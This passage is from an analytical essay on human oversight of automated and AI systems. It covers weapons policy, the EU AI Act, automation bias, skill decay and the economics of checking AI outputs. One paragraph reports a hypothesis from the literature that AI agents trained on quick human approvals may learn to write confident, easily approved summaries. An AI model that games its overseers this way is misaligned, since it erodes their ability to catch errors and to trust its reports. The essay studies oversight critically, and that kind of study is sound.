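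It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. The soldiers presumably knew that they would answer for firing. But their training had concentrated on general threats, covered little about Iraq's weapons or how to recognise false alarms, and taught them to react quickly and trust the system. This left them poorly prepared to understand how the system could go wrong. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

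The engineers who wrote the criteria may have understood the danger better. Under tracing, the person who understands the system need not be the one who operates it. But an engineer in the United States could not see what was happening in the sky over Kuwait, so the engineers' understanding might make them responsible for the accident without enabling anyone to prevent it.

### How control can lapse

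A weapon crew or a hospital can stop satisfying the tracing condition even though the same person is on duty with the same authority and the same stop button. The person may have forgotten how the system fails, or an update may have changed the system. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who remained formally responsible for the accounts while understanding less and less of how the software produced them.

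Tracing requires understanding the system, which is different from being able to do its job unaided. A Patriot operator needs to know what the computer tends to mistake for a missile, but doesn't need to be able to pick out missiles on a bare radar screen. Skill loss threatens control to the extent that people gain this understanding by doing the work. Bainbridge's operators gained it that way, and the programmers who were weaker at debugging after using AI seem to have missed out on it. But a test engineer who has studied hundreds of failures may understand a system well without ever having done its job by hand.

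### Rules for weapons

The US Defense Department issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, calls this a flexible standard, which American diplomats have preferred to fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations.

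The directive requires the armed services to teach operators what a weapon's autonomous functions can and can't do, and to review that training periodically. The review covers the course, but the directive sets no interval for retesting the people who took it. It does require engineers to retest a weapon's software after changing it. The services have their own rules for requalifying weapon crews, so this gap may matter less in practice.

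International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). A group of government experts (the GGE) spent three years on a draft. Under the December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), using autonomous weapons lawfully requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should have a human assess the legal obligations, limit the weapon's targets, area and running time, and be able to deactivate it promptly.

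Under the draft, states should also train operators and commanders to understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, give them understandable displays, and take measures against automation bias. States should review a weapon again after a modification that significantly affects how it selects targets. The draft has no matching provision for an operator whose abilities have changed.

Even a highly skilled operator can't control a weapon that behaves unpredictably. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore describes requirements for realistic testing and predictable targeting as essential to meaningful human control.

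The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but the countries that accepted it disagreed about whether its wording obliged them to do anything. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. Turkey had already stated for the record, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

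The convention's Review Conference in November 2026 left this unsettled. Its members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, and the experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty. The United States had proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Any international duty to keep operators competent is therefore at least two years away and may only ever be advisory.

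### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which applies to civilian systems, is more specific about what the person overseeing a system must be able to do. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

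Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. None of this applies yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

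One could read a duty to maintain skill into Article 26. If a hospital must have a competent overseer, it presumably needs one for as long as it uses the system. But the Act sets no test of competence and no schedule for retesting, so a hospital could break the duty without knowing it.

| Rule | What the person needs | Later checks on the system | Later checks on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Training in the weapon's capabilities and limits | Retesting after software changes | Periodic review of the training, no set retest |
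| UN draft of December 2025 | Training, guidance and understandable displays | New review after significant changes | None |
| EU AI Act | Competence, training, authority and support | Consistent performance over its lifetime, with monitoring by the provider | None specified |

Both the UN draft and the AI Act name automation bias, the tendency of overseers to trust a system too much. Neither gives similar attention to skill decay, which makes that excessive trust harder to correct. Airlines are much further ahead in addressing skill decay, because pilots must pass regular simulator checks to keep flying.

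### Oversight that people can't provide

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, doubts that rules requiring human oversight work. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that most relied on people for tasks that research suggests they do badly, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because an agency can introduce a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the human overseer as the safeguard, and officials and vendors can blame that person when the algorithm fails.

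Imperfect oversight may still be better than none if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, since a caseworker who catches one wrongful refusal in five has helped somebody. But if the promise of oversight is what made the algorithm acceptable, the wrongful refusals the caseworker catches have to be weighed against all those they miss.

Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions. He proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit both to public review before adopting it. This is reasonable, but a test before adoption shows only what overseers can do before they have spent years working with the system. If their skill fades, the agency will need to repeat the test.

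In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person overseeing an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash and protect the driver. After an accident, the overseer absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Air France 447 is one of her main cases.

The prosecution of an Uber test driver fits her description. In 2018 one of the company's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. American investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

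The person nearest to an accident is not always the only one blamed. The Paris appeal court that convicted Air France and Airbus in 2026 considered training and equipment, not only the pilots' actions, though the conviction took 17 years. The tracing condition also supports Elish's complaint, because under it people are responsible only if they could understand what the system might do. If an employer lets an overseer's skill lapse, there is less basis for blaming the overseer and a reason to blame the employer.

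The law may not draw that distinction. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, told KPBS that a commander remains accountable for the use of force because nobody can hold a machine accountable. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the UN experts that accountability is possible only where there is meaningful human control. If both are right, a commander who no longer understands a weapon can be legally accountable for attacks they could not meaningfully control.

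### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, erodes the abilities that supervision requires. A user has to pursue their own goal while authorising the agent's actions and following its plan, reasoning and tool calls, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. After many requests for approval, people stop looking closely at what they approve. They also do less of the underlying task, so they gradually become less able to judge it.

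Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers' inattention could also shape the system they are meant to check. If a company counts quick approvals as a sign of success and trains its agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. No one has yet shown this feedback loop happening through loss of skill.

The paper is a position paper based on other people's research, some of it weak. It twice cites brain recordings of essay writers, which provide very little evidence about lasting ability. It also treats tiredness and lost skill together, although they need different remedies.

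Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't show how well people will adapt, and nobody has followed users of AI agents for long enough to know. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better displays and records would help, but point out that a tired or unskilled overseer may not use an agent's explanation well and may trust the agent more because it gave one.

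Another objection is that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training AI on users' ratings won't reliably produce them if users rate agreeable answers highly. This reply is convincing for present systems, but it leaves open what people would contribute if such systems existed.

Their proposed remedies include regular work without AI, rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, and keeping anyone who benefits from an approval out of the decision. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. This would provide the repeated test that the weapons and EU rules lack.

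Suppose a company plants 20 errors a month. A reviewer who normally catches 90% will catch 15 or fewer in only about 4% of months. If the reviewer's true rate falls to 60%, this will happen in about 95% of months, so the company would almost certainly notice. The company would need to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed before they did damage. The test measures how well someone checks the agent, which may differ from how well they could replace it. And as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, an employer could use the results for other purposes, such as judging staff performance.

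### Do people in the loop help?

"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. An organisation that wanted only the best average result would therefore often have done better to use just one of them.

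The average combines two opposite results, and the difference between them matters for skill. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person worsened its results by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

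This suggests that people need to be good at a task to improve on an AI's answers, perhaps because they otherwise can't tell when to overrule it. If so, deskilling could turn a useful overseer into a harmful one. But the comparison is between different experiments, whose tasks may differ in other ways. Many participants were members of the public doing short tasks, and average accuracy is a poor measure of an overseer whose main job is to prevent a rare disaster.

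In "Automation Bias in Mammography", Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
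| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the automated suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to get the answer right. Even so, they were wrong more than half the time. A hospital that checked only cases where the suggestions were right would therefore see almost no benefit from experience. The study included only five very experienced radiologists. Every image also came with a suggestion, so we can't tell from this study how many of the 12 images with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have got right on their own.

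Overseers can also have good reasons to stop checking. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task alone, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. Checking takes effort from the worker, but much of the loss from errors falls on the institution.

Suppose an AI makes an error in 5% of its reports. Each missed error costs the worker £500 in trouble, or £25 a report on average, and checking a report takes £10 worth of effort. Ignoring the cost of redoing the work, checking is worthwhile for the worker only if they would catch more than 40% of errors. A worker whose catch rate falls from 41% to 39% would go from checking every report to checking none. If each missed error costs the employer £5,000, the employer would still want them to check. A small loss of skill can therefore end oversight even if the worker is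 not lazy or biased and keeps the same job title.

### When the system is better than every expert

The hardest objection to keeping experts in control is that a system may eventually outperform all of them. An expert who overrules it will then usually be wrong, so it is hard to see what their skill adds. The value of that skill depends on whether experts use it to check the system's outputs, to set its aims, or to make it possible to stop the system and do without it.

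#### Checking outputs

Expert skill loses most of its value here. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker who delegates a task and checks the result succeeds with probability

$$p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi\,p_w$$

where $p_a$ is the chance that the AI is right, $\phi$ the share of its errors that the worker catches, and $p_w$ the chance that the worker gets the task right when redoing it. With one of their examples, an AI that is right 65% of the time and a worker who is right 75% of the time, catching half the errors raises the success rate to 78%.

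The formula assumes that the worker never rejects a correct answer. Suppose instead that they reject a share $e$ of correct answers and redo those too. Checking then helps only if

$$(1-p_a)\,\phi\,p_w > p_a\,e\,(1-p_w)$$

If the worker still catches half the errors and is right 75% of the time, the largest tolerable share of false alarms shrinks rapidly as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Correct answers the worker can reject before checking does harm |
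|---|---|
| 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.15% |

An expert checking a system that is 99.9% accurate must reject no more than about one correct answer in 670. Few people are that consistent, and practice may not make them consistent enough.

Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. A traveller can tell whether a route led to the right address, and a program can verify a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. In other cases an organisation can check the output against a later result, such as a biopsy that confirms or refutes a diagnosis. People then control the system mainly by designing good tests and measuring its error rate, which requires some knowledge of the field but much less practice at the task.

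#### Setting aims

Even with a more accurate system, someone still has to decide what it should be accurate about and which mistakes are worse. Tighter criteria for the Patriot battery would have made it less likely to shoot down an ally and more likely to miss a real missile. How much of one risk to accept to reduce the other is a value judgment that people would still have to make with better radar.

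Experts help set a system's aims by identifying what a target omits. An endoscopist can explain that a system rewarded for finding more growths may find many harmless ones, which doctors would then remove at some risk to the patient. But patients also have a claim to decide how much risk they take, and that claim doesn't depend on knowing how to perform a colonoscopy. Setting aims well therefore requires a few experts and the people the system affects, but it gives little reason to keep every practitioner in practice.

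Some aims also rule out delegation however well the machine performs. Hinds says that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, even if the technology improves. If she is right, a human must make these decisions even when a machine would make fewer mistakes. But her argument rests on the value of human participation, so it would apply to an average soldier as much as to an expert.

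#### Stopping and doing without

A stop button gives people control over an automated system only if they can accept the results of pressing it. Suppose a hospital's AI misses 2% of cancers, while doctors who have kept up their diagnostic skills miss 10% and doctors who haven't miss 30%. Then a faulty update raises the AI's miss rate to 15%. The hospital should switch it off if its doctors have kept up their skills, because the miss rate will fall to 10%. Otherwise it should leave the AI on, because switching it off would double the miss rate to 30%.

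The doctors in this example never do better than the AI at its best, but their skill determines how bad the AI can become before the hospital is better off without it. That threshold is 10% in one hospital and 30% in the other. Their skill also affects what the hospital can refuse, because a supplier who knows that a customer can't manage without its system can raise the price or impose worse terms. The AI Act requires a competent person with the authority to stop the system, but this does little for a hospital that has nothing acceptable to fall back on.

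The hospital still has to notice that the AI has got worse, which it can do by comparing a sample of results with later biopsies. It also has to pay for the practice, which becomes harder to justify as the system improves. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) repeats the result that people must do a larger share of the work to keep their fallback skill as AI failures become rarer.

People can keep this kind of control without being able to do the work themselves if the work can stop safely until someone repairs the system. When it can't stop, as in some hospital care, a second AI from a different supplier might be cheaper than a staff of practised doctors. The second system would protect the hospital from a bad update or a price rise by one supplier. It would not protect against the failure of a cloud service that both systems used, or against a mistake that both had learned from similar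 data. The hospital would also still need someone who understood both systems well enough to decide when to switch.
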